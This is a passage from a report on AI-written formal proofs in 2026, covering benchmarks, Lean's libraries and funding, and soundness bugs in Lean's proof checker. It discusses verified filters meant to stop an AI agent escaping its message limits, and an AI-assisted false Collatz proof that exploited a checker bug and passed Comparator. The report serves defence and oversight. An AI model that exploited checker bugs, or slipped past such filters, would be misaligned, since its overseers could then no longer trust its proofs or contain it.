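Above all, the lines of the two proofs differ in how much human work they require. People wrote seL4's proof and have to repair it, so they had good reason to keep it short. Nobody has to read Claude's proof, and a longer one only takes more computing time, as long as the proof checker can get through it. A manager in 2009 could have used the ratio of 23 to 1 to guess how many people a similar project needed, but the 2026 ratio can't be used that way.

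### A proof for an ordinary PC program

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes an attempt to remove one of these limits. Anthropic and Theorem had used musl, a simpler C library than glibc, which most Linux systems use. Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 wanted proofs about x86 programs that use glibc.

The choice of C library can greatly affect how much code a proof has to cover. The library runs setup code before a C program reaches main, the function where the programmer's own code begins. According to Leip, glibc on x86 tends to execute about ten times as many distinct instructions in this phase as musl on RISC-V. Glibc also picks hand-optimised routines to suit the processor. The musl routine for comparing two strings has 14 instructions, 4 of them jumps, while the glibc version that Zellic had to reason about has 316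 instructions and 45 jumps.

The project began in mid-September 2026, and on 30 October Zellic published a Lean proof that covers one such program from start to exit. Leip believes it is the first proof for a complete run of a 64-bit x86 program with glibc. Under the theorem, every run that reaches main ends in a specified way. A run may still crash or get stuck during start-up, but the theorem limits what the program can output in that case.

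Its assumptions are narrower than those of the RISC-V proofs. The processor must match the one in Zellic's development machine, the program's requests to Linux for memory must succeed, and nothing outside may interfere with the program. Like the Anthropic proofs, it covers only a single thread. It is good evidence that proofs about ordinary PC software are feasible, and that a small team with AI help can produce one in about six weeks. The processor model and much of the proof machinery should be reusable, but one proof isn't enough to tell how much work later proofs would take.

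### From "does not crash" to "does the right thing"

For the filter that lets an AI agent's messages leave only for approved addresses, a no-crash proof would be useful because it would rule out memory errors that the agent could exploit to take over the filter. But a filter that forwards every message to every address could also be free of crashes, so the company also needs the formula dest(m) ∈ A, which requires each message's destination to be an approved address. No fuzz harness would supply that formula.

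Anthropic and Theorem also tried proving stronger properties on a smaller scale. OpenNET reports a proof that the zlib decompression code in the Linux kernel conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the format. Claude generated an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that the interpreter conforms to a formal description of how Python behaves.

The proof had removed most of the doubt about the interpreter's code, but only testing could show whether the description matched the Python that people use. The team therefore compared the interpreter with CPython, the standard implementation, on more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. The two agreed on 99.95 per cent of them. According to OpenNET, the remaining programs, about 850, were all known edge cases.

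Google DeepMind produced the most ambitious of these results. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs about the unmodified machine code of libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol behind the Signal messaging app. The proven properties include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a phone's keys cannot use them to read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means that a conversation can become private again after such a theft.

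AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean for these proofs without human help. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that the proof checker cannot show to be correct, and people guided the agent that wrote the specifications. Those lines are only 0.4 per cent of the total, but they are three times as long as seL4's C code, and somebody who understands both cryptography and processors has to read them. The next project can reuse the processor model but will need new specifications.

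### How often AI provers succeed

Announcements tend to feature the programs on which a method worked. Benchmarks give a better idea of how often it works, because they fix the tasks in advance.

*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) tested EasyProver, a system built mostly at Amazon Web Services. It uses Claude Fable 5 without extra training. One agent splits the goal into smaller goals and hands them to other agents, which can do the same. Each agent returns only what it has found, such as a finished lemma, so its failed attempts do not fill up the memory of the agent above it. The hardest proofs took more than 300 agents.

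On VERINA, a set of 189 program-verification tasks, the best score in the original 2025 paper was 4.9 per cent. EasyProver settled all 189 by proving either the statement or its negation. On NTP4VC, which draws 600 proof tasks from existing verification projects, earlier systems scored at most 3 per cent. EasyProver proved 588 and refuted 9.

Since those benchmarks no longer distinguished good provers from better ones, Ganguly and colleagues made a harder one called AEGIS. An AI agent solves programming puzzles in the language Rust, a tool translates the solutions into Lean, and another agent writes statements about them. The translation keeps details that a mathematician would leave out. For example, a program might average two numbers by adding them and halving the sum. If it uses 32-bit numbers, which have a maximum just under 4.3 billion, adding 3 billion to 2 billion overflows, even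 though the average would fit. A prover has to show that the sum cannot overflow before it can prove anything about the result.

EasyProver had 30 minutes for each of 2,000 such statements and proved 52.7 per cent. It proved 84.1 per cent of statements about edge cases but only 31.0 per cent of explicit contracts, which set out what a function requires and what it guarantees. On puzzles rated hard, it proved 37.6 per cent of statements overall. These rates are not an upper limit, since each attempt was limited to half an hour, and some of the unproved statements may be false. However, the programs are puzzle solutions, far smaller than a network driver or a file system. As of October 2026, AI systems could not reliably prove full correctness at a low, predictable price, even for code of this size.

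A controlled evaluation from earlier in the year suggests that proof search is often not what limits agents. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) gave three agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, the 161 tasks of the CLEVER benchmark. For each task, the agent must turn an English description into a formal specification and prove it equivalent to a hidden reference, then write a program and prove that it meets the reference. The benchmark's creators had reported that at most one task was completed from start to finish, while the new agents completed up to 59.

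In Claude's first run at the specification stage, 59 of 161 attempts passed. Only 4 of the others ran out of time. Claude reported an error in the reference specification in 66 cases. In another 22, it concluded that the English allowed two reasonable readings and that it had chosen a different one from the reference. It blamed only its own specification in 9 cases and both specifications in 1. Across all the runs, the audit found faulty references in 80 of the 161 tasks, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. Where the reference was sound, the agents wrote programs and proved them correct in 67.9 to 92.3 per cent of tasks, depending on the agent.

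### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

The tasks in these benchmarks are short. The best evidence that AI can sustain a very long proof comes from mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. In 2024, mathematicians led by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had started a multi-year project to formalize the theorem.

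The main difficulty with a proof this long is organising it. If an intermediate theorem is slightly too weak, the problem may not show up until thousands of steps later, when another step needs the missing part. Large software proofs have the same difficulty, as seL4's developers found with their 150 invariants, so the Fermat result makes it more plausible that AI could manage a proof about a whole operating system.

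Fermat's Last Theorem was easier than that for two reasons. Claude had a published argument to follow, Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of 1995 and the mathematics it builds on, whereas new software comes with no proof on paper. The theorem can also be stated in one line, which is shorter than any operating system's specification. A person can still get that line wrong, but any mathematician can check it in a few minutes.

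Iris, a proof library for reasoning about programs that share memory, offers a comparison closer to software. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that an agent called Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas in the library's four core modules without expert help. These are among the most demanding proofs in program verification. But experts had already done a large part of the work of building such a library by choosing the definitions and dividing the theory into lemmas that could be proved one after another. Aria also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet carried over to the Lean version of Iris, so it was not simply repeating proofs from the same files.

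### Where the specifications came from

People can sometimes avoid writing a specification by using an existing program as one. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), AI agents look for a faster version of a program and prove that it is equivalent to the original. They can replace the whole algorithm, but the new version will reproduce any mistakes in the original.

The large results of 2026 differ in how much new specification they needed.

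| Result | What the AI proved | Source of the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Theorem, 239 harnesses | No input under 64 MB causes a crash | Existing fuzz tests |
| Anthropic, Fermat's Last Theorem | The equation has no solution in positive whole numbers | A margin note from about 1637 |
| Aria, Iris | 4,257 lemmas | The existing library |
| zlib in the Linux kernel | The code conforms to the standard | RFC 1950 |
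| Chaudhuri and colleagues, Signal | Messages stay secret and authentic under stated attacks | An AI agent guided by people |

Only the Signal project had to produce a substantial new specification, and people stayed involved in that project. A verified sandbox for AI agents would resemble Signal more than the other projects in the table, because no standard defines what an agent must be unable to do and someone would have to write one.

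Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications and models. They work at Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, so the conclusion suits their business, but their example is convincing. Before anyone can prove that a queue shared by several threads is correct, they have to decide what "correct" means, including whether items must come out in the order they went in, whether a request for memory can fail, and which operations another thread can interrupt. AI systems are also worse at writing specifications and models than at writing proofs. Tolmach and Klaus cite a benchmark in which AI-written models of real systems scored nearly 100 per cent for syntax but about 46 per cent for agreement with the actual code.

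Agents can do better if they have to test each piece. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write Lean versions of CPython's functions. Python has no precise written definition, so in practice CPython's behaviour defines the language. The agents compared each Lean version with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it, and a second agent then reviewed the work. By 9 November 2026 they had written 613,318 lines of Lean and covered 16 per cent of CPython. They had also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that could crash Python or corrupt its memory. AI is therefore also reducing the work of writing models and specifications, but each one needs checking against something outside the proof, which takes a long time for a large program.

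### What cheap proofs change

When proofs took years, readers could assume the theorem mattered, because nobody would spend 11 person-years on a trivial one. Keles notes that people who heard seL4 called a verified kernel could also rely on its authors' reputations and on years of peer review. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, and most of it will never get that kind of scrutiny. A funder can no longer treat a proof as a sign that someone thought hard about the specification, and has to ask which properties the team proved and under which assumptions.

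Automating proofs could also make verified software easier to maintain, which matters more for a team that plans to disband. *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) describes using language models to build a verified decompressor in Lean. seL4's developers had to structure their proofs carefully so that people could repair them after each code change. Langley suggests that this careful structuring matters much less if a model can redo the proof. Such automation is almost necessary for binaries, because even a new compiler version can change the machine code and invalidate a proof about it.

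Langley's experience comes from one small program, a decompressor for a fixed format. A harder test would be a change like seL4's reply capability, which broke assumptions throughout the proof. If the specification must change with the code, someone who understands the specification still has to approve the new version.

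## What does a proof library provide, and how has the Lean organization built one?

A proof library is a reusable collection of definitions, theorems and verified code. The seL4 team spent almost as much labour on formal specifications, proof tools and libraries as on the correctness proof. A good library spares the next team part of both kinds of work. The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO) has a five-year mission to improve Lean and the libraries and tools that come with it. It has published its plans since 2023, so anyone can compare them with what it delivered.

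### A filter that relies on someone else's proof

The message filter described earlier checks each destination against an approved list A. If A grows to 100,000 addresses, comparing each destination with every entry becomes slow. The programmer might therefore store the list in a hash set, which computes a number from each address and uses it to place the address in one of many small buckets. A lookup then searches only one bucket. When the buckets get full, the hash set creates more and moves every address to its new place. A bug in the move could leave an address in the wrong bucket, where lookups would miss it.

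To prove the new filter correct from scratch, the programmer would have to show that every address is always in the right bucket, including after a move. Lean's standard library already has hash tables with such proofs, which de Moura (2026), in *The State of Lean*, lists among the achievements of 2025. The filter's proof needs only one theorem about them:

contains(insert(H, k), a) ⇔ a = k or contains(H, a)

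In words, after k is inserted into the hash set H, H contains k and everything it contained before. Applying the theorem once per address shows that the finished set contains exactly the addresses in A, and the rest of the filter's proof is unchanged. Because that proof doesn't mention buckets, it still holds if the library's developers find a faster way to arrange the buckets and prove the same theorem for it.

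The theorem requires equal addresses to produce equal numbers. Suppose the company ignores capital letters when it compares addresses, but the number depends on them. Then Bob@example.org and bob@example.org could go into different buckets, and a lookup for one could miss the other. An ordinary library's documentation might mention this requirement, but a programmer who overlooked it would discover the mistake later. In Lean, nobody can use the theorem without first proving that the requirement is met.

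An AI agent might now re-prove the hash set's theorems easily, so a library saves less proving than it used to. It still saves reading, because people have to check what the definitions mean. They have fewer new definitions to check if most come from a library that many projects already use.

### Language, standard library and Mathlib

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. Its standard library, Std, comes with every copy of Lean and contains what most programs need, such as hash tables, text handling and networking. Lean FRO develops both. In 2023, it set the goal of making Std as comprehensive as the standard library of the programming language Rust, but with proofs.

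Mathlib is a separate library of mathematics that volunteers started in 2017. According to Lean FRO, it had 1.56 million lines and contributions from over 300 mathematicians in June 2024. It has since passed 2 million lines. According to the Lean community's *Mathlib maintainers*, a maintainer must give final approval to every change and ensure that the library keeps a cohesive design. This makes Mathlib slower to extend than separate projects, but its parts work together. For example, someone who proves a theorem about matrices can use it with the library's real numbers, complex numbers or polynomials without translating between definitions.

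The filter needs Std and hardly any of Mathlib. A proof about encryption may need a lot of Mathlib's algebra, and a proof about a network protocol needs theory that neither library was designed to include. *CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a third library, meant to do for computer science what Mathlib does for mathematics. Of the three libraries, it is the closest to a shared foundation for verified software and the newest, started in 2025.

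### Tools for the routine steps

Most steps in a software proof are dull. For example, when a program reads entry i of a list xs, the proof must show that i is smaller than the list's length. If earlier lines established that i < n and that n is the length of xs, a person sees at once that i is in range but would still have to write out the step.

Lean's grind command does this kind of work. In another January 2026 talk titled *The State of Lean*, de Moura compares it to a whiteboard shared by several engines. One engine merges expressions that must be equal, here n and the length of xs. Another looks for library theorems that match something on the board, and others do arithmetic. The command produces a Lean proof, which the proof checker examines like any other. It performs poorly on problems that split into thousands of cases, such as large Sudoku-like puzzles.

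Library authors have to mark which theorems Lean's grind tactic should try, so these marks are part of what a library provides. De Moura thinks missing marks are a bottleneck for AI systems, which often write long proofs where one command would be enough. In an experiment in *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, 2026), ten AI agents built a small verified programming language in a weekend, with 52 theorems in about 7,400 lines. One agent got stuck until de Moura told it to read grind's documentation.

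A second command, bv_decide, handles machine arithmetic. The previous section gave the example of averaging two 32-bit numbers, where adding them first can overflow. Programmers avoid the overflow with a trick:

average(a, b) = (a & b) + ((a ^ b) >> 1)

Here & keeps the bits that a and b share, ^ keeps the bits in which they differ, and >> 1 halves the result. This always gives the true average, rounded down, but that is hard to see, and there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of inputs. bv_decide treats each bit as a true-or-false variable and has a solver search for a pair for which the formula gives the wrong answer. If there is none, the solver produces a certificate and a checker verified in Lean confirms it, so a bug in the solver cannot make a false statement pass. De Moura reports that bv_decide solves 96 per cent of a standard collection of such problems, compared with 99 per cent for the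 best unverified solver.

Both commands need a precise mathematical goal, and a program with loops and changing variables isn't one. Lean's mvcgen command produces the goals. It is a generator of verification conditions, meaning statements that together imply that the program meets its specification. It works backwards from the desired result. If x must be at most 10 after the line x := x + 1, then x must be at most 9 before it. For the filter's loop, someone supplies the invariant that every sent message has an approved address, and three conditions come out:

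1. The invariant holds when nothing has been sent.
2. If it holds and dest(m) is in A, it still holds after m joins S.
3. If it holds and dest(m) is not in A, it still holds after the filter deletes m.

These are the three cases of the hand-written proof, and `grind` should be able to prove each of them, though choosing the invariant still takes creativity.

mvcgen works on programs written in Lean, but few companies write their products in Lean. Aeneas, a tool that outside researchers presented in 2022, translates Rust programs into Lean. It exploits a rule of Rust's that while one part of a program can change a piece of data, no other part can access it. A Rust function that adds an entry to a list in place can therefore become a Lean function that takes the old list and returns a new one. The proof never has to consider whether some other pointer leads to the same memory, which takes up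 much of the effort in a proof about C. Rust code marked "unsafe" can break the rule, so this method does not cover it. The theorem is also about the translation, which puts Aeneas in the trusted base. Microsoft uses this route to verify algorithms in SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in its products.

### A team of twenty and its donors

De Moura and Sebastian Ullrich founded Lean FRO in July 2023 under Convergent Research, a non-profit that sets up focused research organizations. Lean FRO's *Mission* (2023) gives its purpose as making Lean self-sustaining within five years. The first funders were Simons Foundation International, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Richard Merkin. The team hired eleven people in its first year and had 20 members by January 2026.

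In July 2025 Alex Gerko, who founded the trading firm XTX Markets, gave $10 million. Half went to Lean FRO for better editing and publishing tools, and half to a new Mathlib Initiative. Lean FRO's *About* lists a first donation from Harmonic, an AI company that builds on Lean, in February 2026. In July 2026 Amazon announced a donation to Lean FRO without disclosing the amount. Amazon Science's *Amazon is investing in the Lean Focused Research Organization* calls it the largest single donation in the organization's history, so it presumably exceeds Gerko's $5 million.

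Lean FRO's roadmaps contain no total budget, but Gerko's grant allows a rough estimate. The grant pays for a team of five for three years, or about $333,000 per person-year including the team's other expenses. At that rate, 20 people would cost about $6.7 million a year. The true figure may be lower, since de Moura, for one, also works for Amazon.

### Promises and deliveries

The organization's years run from August to July. The table compares its roadmaps with its later reports and plans.

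| Year | Main promises | Delivered | Late or unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2023–24) | Standard library with proofs, package registry, downloads of ready-built files, better documentation | Package registry, documentation tool, new arithmetic commands | Reference manual, ready-built files |
| 2 (2024–25) | grind, reference manual, parallel processing, module system, new compiler if time allowed | All of these by the end of 2025 | Ready-built files for Mathlib |
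| 3 (2025–26) | Candidate for version 1.0 of Std, code formatter, new notation for verified programs, faster compiled code | Stronger grind, web and PDF publishing, online workbench in beta testing | Std 1.0, formatter, notation, parts of the compiler work |

Lean FRO delivered most of what it promised, though often months or a year late, which is a respectable record for software. It openly acknowledged that in its first year the reference manual was incomplete and changes to Lean repeatedly slowed Mathlib down.

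The standard library is the most instructive delay because it had the most clearly defined goal. In its third-year roadmap, Lean FRO promised a release candidate by July 2026 in which all fundamental modules would be "fully specified and verified". In its next plan, it aims only to bring the basic modules "close to stabilization" and will keep changing the advanced ones rapidly. The formatter was also delayed. In *Discussion* (Rothgang, 2025), a forum thread about the third-year roadmap, a developer hoped the formatter would work fully by the end of that year, but a year later it was still on the list of planned work.

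In its first roadmap, Lean FRO set a goal of reducing the overhead factor, which it defined as the length of a proof in Lean divided by its length in ordinary prose. The factor was often above 20, and reducing it would have been direct evidence that the tools saved work. After a year, the team concluded that it could not calculate the factor reliably. The measures that improved, such as monthly users (up 49 per cent) and courses that use Lean (up 89 per cent), show adoption rather than how much labour each proof takes.

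The fourth roadmap covers only September 2026 to February 2027 because, Lean FRO explains, the field is changing too quickly to plan a year ahead. For example, Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, at 13 million lines, exceeded the sizes in two of the organization's older targets. Convergent Research's *Lean FRO* lists infrastructure for million-line proofs as a goal for the whole project, and the second-year roadmap aimed for Mathlib to be able to grow to 10 million lines.

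AI also changed the priorities. The new plan includes documentation and error messages that work for AI agents as well as people, a supported way to call Lean from Python, and lean-beam, a tool that lets agents use Lean. For people who verify software, the team plans to finish the new notation, improve mvcgen and let grind and bv_decide work together. It will also speed up SymM, the framework underneath mvcgen, which Aeneas is due to use later. Independent checking of proofs will become routine, partly in response to a soundness bug. The plan leaves out a debugger, which users had wanted for years, because AI agents already find bugs well without one.

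### Libraries that AI agents write

Lean FRO runs three projects that divide the work differently between people and AI systems.

Hex is a set of libraries for exact computation in algebra. People write the specifications, and AI agents write the programs and proofs. The libraries in leanprover's *hex* build on one another, from matrices through determinants to LLL, a method cryptographers use to attack ciphers by finding short vectors in a grid of points. The code that computes is separate from the proofs that connect it to Mathlib, so a program can use LLL without loading Mathlib's two million lines of mathematics. The developers keep all the libraries in one place, where, according to Hex, a change that breaks a later library shows up immediately. Lean FRO describes Hex's speed as competitive with the best unverified software.

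This arrangement suits algebra because its specifications are short and settled. The determinant of a matrix, for example, has had the same definition for two centuries. Hex is therefore weaker evidence that the arrangement would work for components without a standard definition, such as a sandbox.

In Tau Ceti, which began in July 2026, mathematicians write roadmaps of what to formalize, and AI agents write and review all the code. People write the rubrics that the AI reviewers use to look for definitions that miss the intended meaning and theorems that are true only because nothing satisfies their conditions. The proof checker would accept both. Tau Ceti's developers acknowledge that AI-written definitions are untrustworthy at first, but expect trust to grow as more theorems build on them. That is plausible, since a wrong definition usually makes some expected theorem impossible to prove.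 But building trust this way takes time, and it works less well for definitions that few people use.

The developers pay for initial checks and reviews from a budget they say barely exists, and contributors pay for the AI that writes their code. The developers hope large contributors will eventually cover the cost of reviewing.

Palomar, open since August 2026, is a public register of results that accepts work by people or AI systems. Each submission contains a short file stating the claims in readable Lean, a proof of any length, and a description in ordinary language (Tao, *Palomar*, 2026). A program called Comparator checks that the proof establishes exactly the stated claims. A language model then checks whether the description matches them. This second check is weaker because the model can get a subtle difference wrong and may give a different answer if run again. Tao, a mathematician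 on Palomar's advisory board, stresses that these checks fall well short of peer review. Still, a reader gets a short statement to examine and knows which version of the proof supports it.

### What can be finished

Some of Lean FRO's projects had a definite end. The team replaced Lean's old compiler with one written in Lean, which nobody needs to do again. It also published the reference manual and launched the package registry. A small library, such as the determinant part of Hex, can also be complete, meaning that its theorems cover everything in its specification.

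All of these still need upkeep. A theorem stays true, but the text of its proof refers to other theorems by name and relies on how commands such as grind behave, so Lean may no longer accept it when either changes. Lean had 12 releases in 2025. Tau Ceti checks for a new version of Mathlib every hour and has agents repair whatever the new version breaks. A team that plans to disband could instead keep its project on one version of Lean permanently. Its proofs would still work, but they would be hard to combine with newer libraries, and users would miss later fixes, including fixes to the proof checker.

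Fewer changes to Lean would reduce this burden. De Moura promised in January that 2026 would be the last year of significant changes to the language and standard library. That looks optimistic given the latest roadmap, because Std is unfinished and deep changes to the compiler are planned to start in 2027. Compiler changes need not break proofs, but a project that wants to stop maintaining its code should wait to see whether the promise is kept.

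Mathlib will never be finished, because mathematics will keep growing. Its maintainers serve two-year terms that they can renew indefinitely. They get paid help from the Mathlib Initiative, a programme of the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy. In a Lean community (2025) forum thread, Oliver Nash, one of the initiative's leaders, said the initiative could stay within Renaissance Philanthropy indefinitely or become an independent organization.

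According to de Moura, Lean FRO must support itself by August 2028 and become the Lean Foundation. It has no plan to hand its work to outsiders either. Its roadmaps name the Rust and Linux foundations as models, and both depend heavily on fees from member companies. At the rate estimated above, a team of the present size would need $6–7 million a year.

Lean's prospects look better than seL4's did when CSIRO dropped the project in 2021, because several rich companies now depend on Lean. According to Amazon Science, one reason to pay an outside body instead of building the tools in-house is that customers and regulators find a proof easier to trust when they can inspect the tools behind it. XTX Markets provided further support in the autumn. The weak point is Lean's dependence on a few large backers. Amazon is both the largest known donor and de Moura's employer, and losing a large member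 would hurt a foundation that has few of them. The five years have paid for the start of a permanent institution rather than a product with a fixed scope.

### Direct and indirect uses in AI safety

The most direct use so far is Amazon's. Its Bedrock AgentCore service lets companies set limits on what their AI agents may do, such as letting an agent refund up to $100 without asking a person. Companies write these limits in a policy language called Cedar, and Amazon Science reports that Amazon's engineers use Lean to prove the language correct. According to Lean's home page, the engineers write a model of Cedar in Lean, prove security properties of the model, and then run the model and the real Rust code on the same inputs to check that they agree. The proof therefore covers the model, and the model's match with the running code is tested rather than proved.

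Lean FRO's own outputs contribute to AI safety less directly. grind, bv_decide and mvcgen could help someone verify a sandbox or a network filter, but that person still has to write the specification and do the project. SymCrypt is one such project, and it protects ordinary data as well as AI companies' secrets. Palomar and the proof checker also help, more immediately, with deciding whether to accept a proof that an AI system has written. Mathlib and Tau Ceti contribute mainly by providing the mathematics that some security proofs need, though most of their theorems will never be part of a safety argument.

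Lean also makes AI systems more capable, which a funder concerned with AI risk has to consider. Amazon Science says that generating Lean proofs played a key role in training models that now solve research-level problems, and Google DeepMind built its AlphaProof system on Lean. General improvements to Lean and Mathlib help that training as well as Lean's other uses. A grant for a verified policy language or network filter would improve safety more relative to how much it advances AI capabilities.

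## What can go wrong after a proof has been accepted?

An accepted proof supports a claim about a real system only if the proof checker rejects invalid proofs, the specification means what its readers think it means, and the system behaves like its formal model. In 2026 people found failures of all three kinds, many with the help of AI.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, otherwise triples it and adds 1, and then repeats with the result. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number leads to 1, and extensive testing has found no exception.

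On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof that the conjecture is false. Lean accepted the proof, but it was worthless because it exploited a soundness bug in Lean's proof checker. Kumar had produced it with AI help. He is a co-author of Candle, a rival checker, and the stunt helped to launch a company that uses Candle.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the bug concerned data types defined in terms of themselves, such as a tree in which every branch holds a list of smaller trees. To handle such a definition, the checker builds an extra type internally. In some cases this step dropped a piece of the original definition, so the checker never examined that piece, even if it was nonsense. That was enough to derive a contradiction, and in ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement, including that the Collatz conjecture is false.

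Ordinary Lean code couldn't trigger the bug, because the part of Lean that reads source code examines the piece that the proof checker missed. Kumar's proof bypassed that part and gave its definition directly to the proof checker. Some people suggested forbidding such bypasses, but de Moura thinks that would be a mistake. An attacker could instead tamper with Lean's stored files or memory, so the checker has to reject bad definitions on its own.

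On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short derivation of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later and released a corrected version the same day.

Surprisingly, a second checker had also accepted the proof. nanoda is an independent checker for Lean, written by a different person in a different programming language, and it did examine the part that Lean's checker skipped. But it had an unrelated bug that kept it from verifying a name in one kind of expression. The skipped part contained an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted because of this bug. nanoda's developer had fixed the bug a week before Gopinathan's report, but Kumar's copy was a week old. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the public report of nanoda's bug.

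### Eight soundness bugs in a month

Kumar's bug was one of several. Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026, six days before Gopinathan's report, announced the fix for a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search the checker with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. The release notes of 10 August list three more soundness bugs from that search and a mistake that may also have been a soundness bug. The release notes of 21 August add another three soundness bugs.

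| Release | New soundness bugs fixed | Found by | Would nanoda have caught them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | 1 | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Not reported |
| 28 July | 1 | Kumar, with AI help | Only an up-to-date copy |
| 10 August | 3 | OpenAI | Yes |
| 21 August | 3 | OpenAI | 2 of the 3 |

A proof checker depends on other programs that nobody has verified. One of the August bugs was in the run-time software the checker runs on. On a machine with enough memory, a counter could overflow and corrupt the checker's data. Lean's developers also stopped supporting older versions of an outside arithmetic library because its bugs could make Lean calculate wrongly in rare cases.

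Of the eight bugs found in a month, the last three need deliberately constructed input, according to Lean's release notes of 14 September 2026, so they matter to people who check proofs from strangers and hardly at all to people who check their own. Lean's developers had found very few such bugs in the preceding years, Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche*. Breitner, who works for the Lean organization, attributes the change to AI models becoming very good at finding bugs. The bugs were presumably there all along, and honest users rarely ran into them.

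Other proof assistants have the same problem. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), who created Isabelle, mentions soundness bugs in it and traces a number of those in Rocq to recursive functions that use pattern matching.

### Independent checkers and Comparator

People who receive a Lean proof from an untrusted source can run it through Comparator, the program that Palomar uses. The Lean Language Reference describes how it works:

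1. Someone writes the statement of the theorem in a trusted environment.
2. Comparator builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox, because Lean files can run arbitrary code while Lean processes them.
3. It exports the finished proof as plain data.
4. Outside the sandbox, it reads the data, runs the proof through the proof checker again and confirms that the proved statement is the one from step 1.

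This stops a submission from redefining what "theorem" means or tampering with Lean itself, but it cannot make up for a faulty checker. Kumar's bug worked even through Comparator, according to Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026, and so did one of the bugs found by OpenAI and fixed in the release of 10 August. Users still have to trust Lean's logic, the sandbox, Comparator's own code and whoever wrote the statement in step 1.

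Running a second checker in step 4 helps because a false proof then has to pass both. Lean's *Comparator* lists nanoda as an optional second checker, and after the Collatz case the developers made it the default on Comparator's public website.

Paulson doubts that second checkers are worthwhile. Lean has to store every proof in full so that it can be rechecked, which takes a lot of memory. Paulson compares this to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, after a breakdown, that the spare doesn't start either. On 30 July he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own checker had missed. Two days later de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the mistakes from OpenAI's first search. Those were deliberate tests, so Paulson can still say that no second checker has exposed a false proof in ordinary use. But the extra checks are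 meant for proofs written by AI systems, and a deliberate attack is the relevant test for such proofs.

Paulson also points out that Lean's checker has built-in rules for complicated data types, and Kumar's bug was in the code for those rules. Isabelle's developers instead derive such types outside the checker from a few simple axioms, so a mistake in the derivation cannot produce a contradiction. This takes a lot of work, but they only had to do it once. Lean's developers are now moving partly in the same direction, with simpler checkers and a tool that rebuilds complicated types from basic ones.

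They also run the Lean Kernel Arena, a public contest between proof checkers. It tests every entrant on invalid proofs, valid proofs and corner cases, and ranks them first by how many invalid proofs they accept. By December 2026 there were 36 entrants. Having many checkers helps only if they fail in different ways. For example, lean4lean took its handling of data types from the official checker, so it also had Kumar's bug.

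### Proof checkers that people have verified

A more thorough remedy is to prove that the checker never accepts a contradiction. Mario Carneiro has been working on this for years with lean4lean, which combines a checker with a formal account of Lean's logic. The proof did not yet cover the data types involved in Kumar's bug, and according to de Moura, finishing that part would have exposed the bug.

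Breitner reached this goal sooner with another checker, con-leche. Claude wrote the checker and its proof in Lean under Breitner's close supervision, and it was ready by mid-October. De Moura (2026) explains the theorem in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. The definitions and theorems in any collection that con-leche accepts can all be read as statements about sets, in a way that makes all the theorems true. No reading makes a contradiction true, so con-leche cannot accept one, provided that set theory is consistent.

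Although con-leche is a verified checker, it executes about 30 per cent fewer instructions than the official checker on Mathlib and checks the whole library in about 100 seconds. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, people used con-leche to check it.

Two gaps remain. The first is that the official checker checked con-leche's proof, which is somewhat circular. However, if the known soundness bugs take deliberate effort to trigger, a proof is unlikely to hit one by accident. The second is that nobody has verified Lean's compiler, which turned con-leche into machine code. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust and used Aeneas, which converts Rust programs into Lean, to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. A false proof would now get past both versions only if two unrelated compilers had similar faults. Lean users can run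 their proofs through both versions and several other checkers with one command. Other proof assistants have verified checkers too. Candle is a verified version of HOL Light, a proof assistant with a very small core, and Paulson calls it the ultimate choice for anyone mainly concerned with soundness.

Proof size may soon be a bigger obstacle than soundness. Xena's post on Lean-checked proofs describes an attempt to compile Claude's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that ran out of memory. Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura mentions another project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. He says the current way of running outside checkers cannot handle developments of that size. If only a few companies can afford to recheck a proof, having many checkers is less of a safeguard.

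### Would anyone notice a false proof?

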